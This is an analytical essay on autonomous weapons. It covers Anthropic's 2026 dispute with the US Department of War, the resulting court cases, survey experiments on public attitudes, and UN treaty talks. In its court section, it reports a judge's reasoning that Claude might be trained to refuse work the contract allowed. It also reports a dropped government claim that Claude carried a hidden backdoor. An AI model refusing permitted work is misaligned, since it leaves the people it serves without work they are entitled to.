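Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists signs that the department had not objected to these limits. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

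In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a term into all AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Fortune (2026) reported that the existing contract had also ruled out "lethal" or "kinetic" uses in general. If so, Anthropic was willing to help with killing as long as a person remained involved. According to the trade site PPC Land, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company already supported 98 to 99 per cent of the military's possible uses.

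In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two refusals. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, even where it was legal. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI was not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department to make it more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

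Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that they would not work well enough yet. This resembles Arkin's position that armies should wait until robots do better than soldiers, and it has little in common with the view that a machine should never decide to kill. The private emails that the court describes match the public statement. On 15 January, Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military expertise.

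But reliability was probably not the only reason. In an essay published the same month, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent what he called AI-enabled totalitarianism, and discussed autonomous weapons as well as surveillance. Heyns had a similar worry about an army that never questions its commanders, and more accurate weapons would increase that danger. The February statement contains only a brief allusion to it, in a call for proper oversight and guardrails. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", which would be an odd objection if the restrictions were purely technical. Amodei may have put the technical reason first because the Pentagon was more likely to accept it.

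The terms were also vague about some weapons. A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" might allow a system that shoots down missiles, since nobody dies, but Amodei's statement defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved, which would include such a system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A general could reasonably object to having to make that call, because an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive.

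### What the government did

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to act if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger and as essential. According to Fortune, Anthropic also said that the department's latest contract wording had "made virtually no progress" on either restriction.

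On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He wrote that he would never allow a "radical left, woke company" to dictate how the military fights. An hour later Hegseth announced the designation, told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

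The government mainly argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a company that dislikes one lawful use today may dislike another next year, perhaps in the middle of a war. In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted a role in approving operations and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a real one. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that operation, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to it. Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, so the two sides disagreed about whether setting terms of sale amounts to making military decisions.

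The Pentagon denied wanting the weapons that Anthropic refused to support. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Taken literally, the two sides hardly disagreed about weapons, but "human involvement" could mean that an officer launches a drone that then picks its own targets. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not forbid that.

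There is good evidence that some officials did not really think Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract reflected a shared principle of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI published part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. It bars the Pentagon from using them to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

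That clause is much weaker than Anthropic's. US policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the clause lets the Pentagon decide when human control is necessary, which Anthropic's terms did not. OpenAI replied that its models would run only on remote servers, under its own safety software, while a fully autonomous drone would need a model on board. A drone that lost its radio link could not use a remote model, but the model could still choose targets for weapons that stayed connected. In an internal memo leaked in March, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" and wrote that OpenAI had accepted it to placate its employees. He later apologised for the tone.

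Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses of its models on classified systems a few days earlier. In April 2026 Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. Its contract reportedly included a statement that the models were not meant for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no power to veto the government's decisions. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had almost finished moving its classified work to other suppliers. There is no sign that Anthropic's refusal, which led the Pentagon to change suppliers, changed what the Pentagon could do with AI.

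### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a hidden "backdoor". Once Claude is installed on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see how anyone uses it. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight the ruling.

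A federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering the second law, refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a country at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas was more worried about future models, saying that AI would be totally different in three months.

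On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Katsas's opinion that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. This is better than the backdoor argument, because Anthropic does control how it trains the next model. But it would apply to any AI supplier with strong opinions, and Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

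The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

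Both courts were examining the government's motives. Neither had to decide whether Anthropic refused out of conviction.

### Was it just business?

Google's experience makes staff retention the most plausible commercial motive for limits. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs, and many of Anthropic's joined because it emphasised safety. Some of its competitors' employees shared that concern. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists employees of OpenAI and Google among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over its Pentagon deal. Anthropic would probably have lost staff if it had given in, but it is much less clear that it would have lost enough to outweigh being shut out of defence work. A softer contract like OpenAI's might have satisfied most of them.

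Fear of lawsuits explains very little, although Amodei's statement that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that endangered American troops and civilians could reflect concern about liability. US contractors that build to the government's specifications are immune from most such lawsuits, provided, under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, that they warned the government of the dangers they knew about. A company worried mainly about being sued could therefore have warned the Pentagon and then signed. The protection is less certain for a general-purpose model that the government did not specify, so liability may have played a small part.

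The government attributed Anthropic's refusal to concern for its reputation. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. Anthropic did benefit, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order. But the two restrictions had been in its terms for about two years, while hardly anyone outside the government knew or cared about them. Amodei also defended them in private emails for weeks before he published his statement. The publicity may have made it harder for him to back down later, but that does not show that he wanted it.

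Companies sometimes support rules because the rules will hurt their rivals more. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make this complaint about American controls based on computing power, since small companies often cannot afford the paperwork that large ones can. The 2022 promise not to arm robots partly fits this pattern. Ghost Robotics, a competitor of Boston Dynamics that sells to the US military, had shown a robot dog with a rifle on its back in 2021, and a stigma on such products would have hurt the company. A treaty against autonomous weapons might also suit the biggest AI companies, because the weapons do not need their products. Gupta and Reddie note that Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on cheap hardware.

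Anthropic's restrictions bound nobody else, and OpenAI took the business the same day. Anthropic does support some rules that burden rivals, such as controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and in his statement Amodei openly sought to preserve America's lead in AI. He also wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic wants democracies to win an AI race but objects to two ways the United States might use the technology. Its position is quite far from that of the researchers of 2015, who wanted nobody to start a race in AI weapons.

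The strongest evidence of conviction is the money Anthropic stood to lose. It told Judge Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. Because it was suing for relief, it had good reason to estimate its losses generously. Amodei also could not have known on 26 February how far the government would go, and may have thought that Hegseth was bluffing. Still, Hegseth had told him in person what would happen, and Amodei refused anyway. Commercial interest probably made the refusal easier, but it seems unlikely to have been enough on its own.

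### Companies that sell weapons

No large arms manufacturer signed the 2018 pledge. Weapons companies tend to make the same case for autonomy as Arkin and the US government. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American drone maker Anduril, often says that there is no moral high ground in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, but it is a reasonable argument against landmines, though it does not show that a drone should choose its own targets when a person could choose them.

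Thales, a French company that makes missiles and radars, is an exception. In January 2019 its chief executive, Patrice Caine, called for international rules against killer robots and said that Thales would not build them. This is better evidence of conviction than a signature from a software company with no military customers, because Thales could have sold such weapons. It is still not very strong evidence, because the French government, a major shareholder and customer, was also saying at the time that it would not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, so Thales may have given up few sales at home.

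Technology companies and arms makers overlap. In August 2019 the Dutch peace group PAX rated 50 technology companies on their military work and on whether they had promised not to contribute to autonomous weapons. It put 21, including Amazon and Microsoft, in its category of highest concern and only seven, including Google, in its best category. Google has since dropped the policy that earned it the rating. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms makers are now forming partnerships with leading AI companies, so fewer of those companies can promise restraint without giving up income.

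This should make future promises more informative. We learn almost nothing from a company's limit until someone offers to pay for the forbidden product, and we learn a lot if the company keeps the limit after a customer asks for the product and threatens to leave. It would also help to know whether the company supports a treaty that would bind it and its rivals equally. The 2015 signatories asked for such a treaty, but Amodei did not mention one in his February 2026 statement.

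Anthropic's stated reason can be tested in another way, because it should no longer apply once the models are reliable enough. If unreliability is the real objection, the company ought to be able to say how rarely a weapon must hit the wrong target, compared with a trained soldier, before it would supply the software. Amodei's statement gave no such figure. If Claude met that standard and Anthropic still refused, the company would be acting on principle or protecting its reputation. If Anthropic dropped the restriction while the models were still making serious mistakes, the threat of losing business would explain the decision much better than any improvement in the technology.

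## Survey experiments on which reasons move the public, 2016 to 2026

In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 per cent opposed their use, 21 per cent supported it and 17 per cent were not sure. About two-thirds of the opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line, and about half agreed that they would be unaccountable.

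Polls that ask people to pick reasons from a list are a poor guide to which reasons matter. People who dislike a weapon tend to agree with most criticisms of it, so their choices don't show which reasons changed their minds. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, give each group slightly different information, and then ask everyone the same question. Suppose a thousand people read about a planned drone strike, and half of them also read that the drone makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot. Because the split is random, the two halves should be much alike in age, politics and attitudes to war. If 50 per cent of those who read the extra sentence approve of the strike, compared with 20 per cent of the others, the sentence almost certainly caused the difference. The experiment measures how far a reason can change people's opinions, which may differ from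 why they held those opinions in the first place.

### Horowitz's experiment and Carpenter's objections

The political scientist Michael Horowitz published an early survey experiment on autonomous weapons in 2016. Among Americans who received no extra information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concluded that opposition depends on context. He thought it too early to claim that the weapons violate the "public conscience" of the Martens Clause.

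Charli Carpenter, who had run a survey on the subject in 2013, objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that the scenarios gave people reasons to favour the weapons but no reasons to oppose them, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. Horowitz replied that earlier research had already found opposition, so the useful test was whether favourable information could weaken it. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it leaves open whether unfavourable information would have increased opposition by as much.

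Carpenter also argued that conscience is different from opinion, because people can support a weapon for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. When respondents to the 2013 survey explained their answers in their own words, opponents tended to cite moral principles, while the vast majority of supporters cited protecting American forces rather than civilians. Horowitz's scenarios may therefore have made self-interest more prominent without changing anyone's view of what was right. Horowitz answered that people often find their moral attitudes hard to put into words. He added that answers to a plain question about autonomous weapons reflect views on weapons as well as on autonomy, since a pacifist would object to a drone whether or not it was autonomous.

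### Mistakes, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Aversion?* by making people choose between two drones. In June 2022, 999 American adults read about a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Its commander was planning to strike a suspected training camp in a village, using either a drone whose remote pilot chose the target or one whose software did. Respondents could not call off the strike, so their answers reflect views on autonomy much more than views on war.

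Only 7 per cent of the group that read nothing about risk chose the autonomous drone. The other four groups read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and one of them also read that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The table shows how each change in the text affected the odds of choosing the autonomous drone.

| What the group read | Compared with | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone |
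|---|---|---|
| The two drones are equally risky | No information about risk | 2.0 times as high |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | Equal risk | 10.2 times as high |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | Piloted drone somewhat riskier | 1.2 times as high, which could be chance |
| Equal risk, and officers are accountable | Equal risk | No significant change |

Odds compare the people who choose something with those who don't, so 7 per cent means odds of 7 to 93. From that starting point, the ratios imply that about 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal, about 60 per cent when it was somewhat safer for civilians, and about two-thirds when it was much safer. By far the largest increase was between equal risk and somewhat safer.

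Many people seem to assume that machines make more mistakes than people do. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 300 Americans to guess the risk of hitting the wrong people, the average answers were about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the piloted one. In the main experiment, about a third of respondents apparently rejected the autonomous drone even when it was much safer for civilians. They may have objected in principle or not believed the figures.

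Promising that officers would be held accountable made no measurable difference, but with only about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone people preferred. Lawyers and campaigners therefore seem to worry more about the accountability gap than the public does.

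The evidence on dignity is limited and correlational. A month after the main experiment, 836 respondents said how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This correlation is partly built into the measure, because the statement that only humans should kill humans nearly restates the opposition it is supposed to explain. The correlation also weakened when the autonomous drone was safer for civilians.

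In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by software and being killed by a pilot, but 41 per cent thought being killed by software was less ethical. Some respondents to the main experiment gave reasons similar to the dignity argument without using the word "dignity", such as that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

These results partly undermine Rosert and Sauer's expectation that the public would react viscerally to the dignity argument. Some people react strongly to the idea of a machine killing, but most of the Americans in this experiment gave more weight to the number of mistakes. Rosert and Sauer are still right to warn that better machines could defeat the argument about mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend using both arguments, which seems sensible.

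People who changed their answer may still have firm moral views. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, classify attitudes by whether they rest on moral conviction and by whether they concern the nature of the weapon or its results. In two American surveys, they found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Somebody who opposes autonomous weapons in order to protect civilians has a good reason to switch sides if the weapons turn out to protect them better, as Arkin hoped they would, so the same humanitarian motive could explain both answers.

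### Other countries and other military uses of AI

Until recently, nearly all the experiments used American respondents, and many described the target as terrorists, which may have made people more willing to approve of any weapon. *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limitations with a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, with hypotheses and methods set before data collection. The experiment varied what respondents were told about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

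Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the results, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, the type of enemy had no significant effect, and support was highest in China. Somewhat surprisingly, facing an aggressive state did not make people keener on the weapons. But the scenario described an enemy to fight, not a rival building the same weapons, so it did not test fear of losing a race.

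A larger study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), compared autonomous weapons with other military uses of AI. It surveyed 9,000 people in early 2026, a thousand in each of nine countries. Everyone rated the same six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so the study was not an experiment. The table gives the average ratings for three of the uses in eight of the countries. The ninth country, China, had the highest average across all six uses.

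| Country | Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
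| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and a drone that hunts individuals would probably have scored lower.

The study also provides some evidence on pacifist and humanitarian motives. People who were less willing to accept military force tended to dislike all six uses of military AI, as one would expect of pacifists. Each point lower on a seven-point scale of hawkishness went with an average rating 0.17 points lower. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions gave lower ratings to the fully autonomous weapon, but this objection was almost unrelated to the average rating of the six uses. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society, with each point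 of agreement associated with a rating 0.45 points higher. Many respondents may have been judging AI as they know it from daily life more than they were judging weapons.

People who thought AI was dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because they expect its enemies to have it. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were also slightly more supportive. These are only correlations, though, and people who follow the news closely might see both more danger and more military value in AI.

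### Wanting to keep up and to be bound together

In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested how 2,500 Americans responded to other countries' development of lethal autonomous weapons. Learning that rivals were already developing the weapons raised support for them, and so did learning that allies were. Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

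Fear may not explain everything, since news of an ally's programme also had an effect. Few Americans expect Britain to attack them, so this news may have influenced opinion by making the weapons look normal or the United States look slow.

In this experiment, competition made Americans keener to build the weapons but neither more nor less supportive of limits. This is a problem for the idea that fear of being overtaken leads to support for limits. A government might still seek a treaty because it fears a rival, but it probably can't count on voters to make the same connection.

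Gallup polling from 2025 suggests that American support for autonomous weapons depends partly on whether other countries develop them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a survey of 3,128 adults that spring. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are building the weapons. That is an exaggeration, since almost a third of Gallup's respondents were still opposed.

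A few months later the University of Maryland asked 1,202 adults about a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74 per cent were in favour, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Respondents had first read arguments on both sides. Majorities found the opposing arguments convincing, including that limits on the United States could give its enemies an advantage, but most of them supported the treaty anyway.

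If both polls are accurate, at least 27 per cent of Americans hold both views, because 53 and 74 add up to 27 more than 100. The true overlap is probably larger, but this is only a rough check because the polls used different samples and wording. The two views are consistent, since one question is about what to do if others go ahead and the other is about whether everyone should stop. The two equal rivals in the earlier invented example would also race without a treaty but sign one if cheating was unlikely enough.

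In February 2026 the think tank ITIF gave Americans a middle option in a survey question about AI-controlled weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49 per cent wanted the country to research these weapons without deploying them, 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy them, and 13 per cent opposed even research. Two countries could both follow the most popular policy and still end up in a race, because a rival cannot easily tell research from preparation for war.

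### Hypothetical drones and weak opinions

Participants were told how often each drone would hit the wrong target, and most apparently accepted the figures. In a real war, the figures would come from an army or a manufacturer with a reason to make them look good, and opponents would dispute them. The large shift towards the autonomous drone shows what many people would choose if they believed it was safer, but not that they would believe it.

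Opinions on the subject are also weak. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, 22 per cent of Americans and 33 per cent of French respondents gave no rating for the fully autonomous weapon. Americans who answered agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control (an average of 6.05 out of 7), yet they gave an average rating of 4.31 to a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Some may have pictured the machine destroying only equipment, but others had probably never considered the two ideas together.

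Small changes in wording can strongly affect survey answers when people have not thought much about a question. In a March 2026 poll for the advocacy group ARI (2026), 66 per cent of Americans wanted military safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The question combined these two issues from the Anthropic dispute, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how many people cared about weapons.

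The Chinese results are especially difficult to interpret. An Ipsos poll from December 2018, reported by Amnesty International USA, found that 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, while both 2026 studies found more support in China than elsewhere. Chinese opinion may have changed, or the different questions may have produced different answers. Respondents may also be reluctant to criticise weapons that their government is building.

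Even clear majorities often have little effect on policy. In the 2018 poll, 74 per cent of South Koreans, 59 per cent of Russians and 52 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, yet all three governments had just refused to support treaty negotiations. Few people choose a party for its position on these weapons, so governments can usually ignore public opinion about them. An American president would probably face little public resistance to a treaty, but could also win majority support for the weapons by pointing to a rival that was building them.

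## From the war in Ukraine to the November 2026 conference

For the first eight years of the Geneva talks, delegates argued mostly about future weapons. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made those weapons seem much closer. Both armies came to depend on small, remotely piloted drones and learned to jam each other's radio links. One response was to let software finish the attack. The pilot selects a vehicle on a screen, and the drone keeps following it after the signal fails. Because a person still chooses the target, this is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, but the tracking software already has much of what it would need to search for targets itself.

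It is uncertain how far armies have gone beyond this. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that armies have used "AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but that phrase could include software that only recommends targets. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) think that drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

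### How the war changed the arguments

In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted a ban before anyone had built the weapons. In November 2026 Brazil's delegate told the Geneva conference that the weapons were already in use and that states were "late in developing these norms", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The war in Ukraine made the humanitarian case more urgent but also made a ban harder to get, as Pakistan had warned in 2013.

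Some of the evidence that supporters now cite concerns technology other than autonomous weapons. The Guardian reported that Israel and the United States had used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that the US military reportedly aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. A hundred officers sharing the work would have six minutes per decision, which is still little time to decide whether to bomb a building. These figures are a good reason to worry about human judgment in war, but a weaker reason for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because software that only recommends targets falls outside the agreed definition.

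Opponents of limits changed their arguments too. Russia used to call the debate premature because autonomous weapons did not exist yet. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare the conference, according to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate said that his country already saw big advantages in them, including less harm to the people whom humanitarian law protects. The American delegate wanted the expert group to keep up with "state practice", meaning what armies do with the weapons, and suggested that governments exchange experience voluntarily.

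Singapore's objection at the same meeting was more practical. Its delegate shared the hope for binding rules but thought a premature treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using the weapons. South Africa argued instead that rising military spending and tension between the powers were reasons to negotiate, a concern close to fear of the race itself. The war has not moved all governments in the same direction, and most seem to have found in it a new argument for what they already wanted.

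### Votes in the General Assembly

UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons changed little in these years. The first resolution passed the Assembly's First Committee by 164 votes to 5 in 2023. A year later, 161 states voted in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Support fell to 156 in November 2025 and rose to 163 in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

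The main change was that the United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025, while India moved the other way. Neither country wanted a treaty at any point, so a yes vote is weak evidence that a state will accept binding rules. The voting record does not link the American change to events on the battlefield.

### Seventy-six states ready to negotiate

A better measure of support is whether a state would negotiate on a particular text. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the chair's draft was good enough to start negotiations from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 such states by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, some of them through a statement by the African Group, and four more joined at the expert group's last session, which began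 on 31 August. Of these 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW and so have a say in its decisions, and they make up a majority of its 128 parties.

Some of the 76 states that were ready to negotiate on a draft had never said that they supported binding rules. Support was also less common among the most active countries than worldwide. Of the 26 that spoke most often in March 2026, 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position. Worldwide, 130 of nearly 200 states support one in general. The number of speeches is a crude measure of interest, though, since a delegation may speak often simply to obstruct.

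The group included countries that could lose from limits on autonomous weapons. Norway helped coordinate the joint statement that Brazil read out in the final session. The Norwegian state owns just over half of the arms maker Kongsberg, whose anti-ship missile can recognise its target by itself. France and Germany, which joined a similar call in October, also want autonomy for their armed forces. The French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. Germany has paid for AI-guided attack drones for Ukraine. These governments apparently expect a treaty to allow most of what they are building, and a treaty based on the two-tier approach probably would.

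### What the September text kept and lost

The 76 states had endorsed versions of the draft written between May 2025 and the start of the last session. The text that the group adopted by consensus on 4 September was weaker. It kept the description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, along with a statement that armies need control and human judgment to comply with humanitarian law. It also kept restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with that law, measures to reduce bias and other risks, and the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The losses, as Human Rights Watch and delegates at the preparatory meeting listed them, included:

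- the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, so that users can foresee what a weapon will do and investigators can reconstruct what it did
- a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets
- a fresh legal review after someone modifies a weapon
- references to the design and development of weapons, as opposed to their use
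- ethical considerations
- references to international law beyond humanitarian law, such as human rights law

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks on a road, but the drone finds none and its software starts attacking trucks instead. The dropped requirement on authorisation would have required the army to have a person approve the change. Under the adopted text, the army must still obey the general rule against attacking civilians, but the text doesn't specifically require its engineers to prevent the switch. The ICRC's delegate called the lack of such practical guidance a missed opportunity.

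Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts. Armies want reliable weapons, but states may still oppose a legal duty to have them, since other governments could accuse an army of breaching it and use traceable software as evidence. The removal of design and development is a clearer sign of motive, because rules that apply only to use don't restrict work in laboratories or on test ranges, an outcome China also wanted in 2018 and India in 2025.

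Brazil's delegate complained that the final text did not even acknowledge that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate or limit. This omission is hard to reconcile with Russia's position that existing law is sufficient.

Delegates then disagreed about what to do with the result. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Its delegate gave the review of modified weapons, one of the lost subjects, as an example of work that needed more time. Austria replied in effect that more discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if they would only repeat earlier discussions. The ICRC's delegate used twelve different words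 for "completed" to describe the old mandate, to discourage delegates from renewing it.

### What Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine wanted

On 22 October 2026, 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group, led by Ireland, also included Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany. It wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027, compared with 30 days in total over the previous three years, and to deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting of CCW parties.

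Accounts conflict on the European position at the November conference. The Guardian's report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, counts European and NATO states among those that supported or would accept a new protocol, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

At the preparatory meeting in September, France said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus. Germany's delegate was vaguer, saying that the September text looked like an excellent result "after a few nights rest" and speaking of deepening work on "a meaningful instrument". Both countries then signed the October call for a draft protocol. Britain did not sign. In September it had asked for a mandate with broad support but had not mentioned negotiations or a treaty.

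Unless their positions changed within a month, France and Germany wanted to negotiate a protocol but were willing to settle for less. Britain had not asked for a protocol. The report that all three countries resisted one is right about Britain. For France and Germany, it may reflect concessions late in the conference, or their older preference for a political declaration, which they proposed together in 2017.

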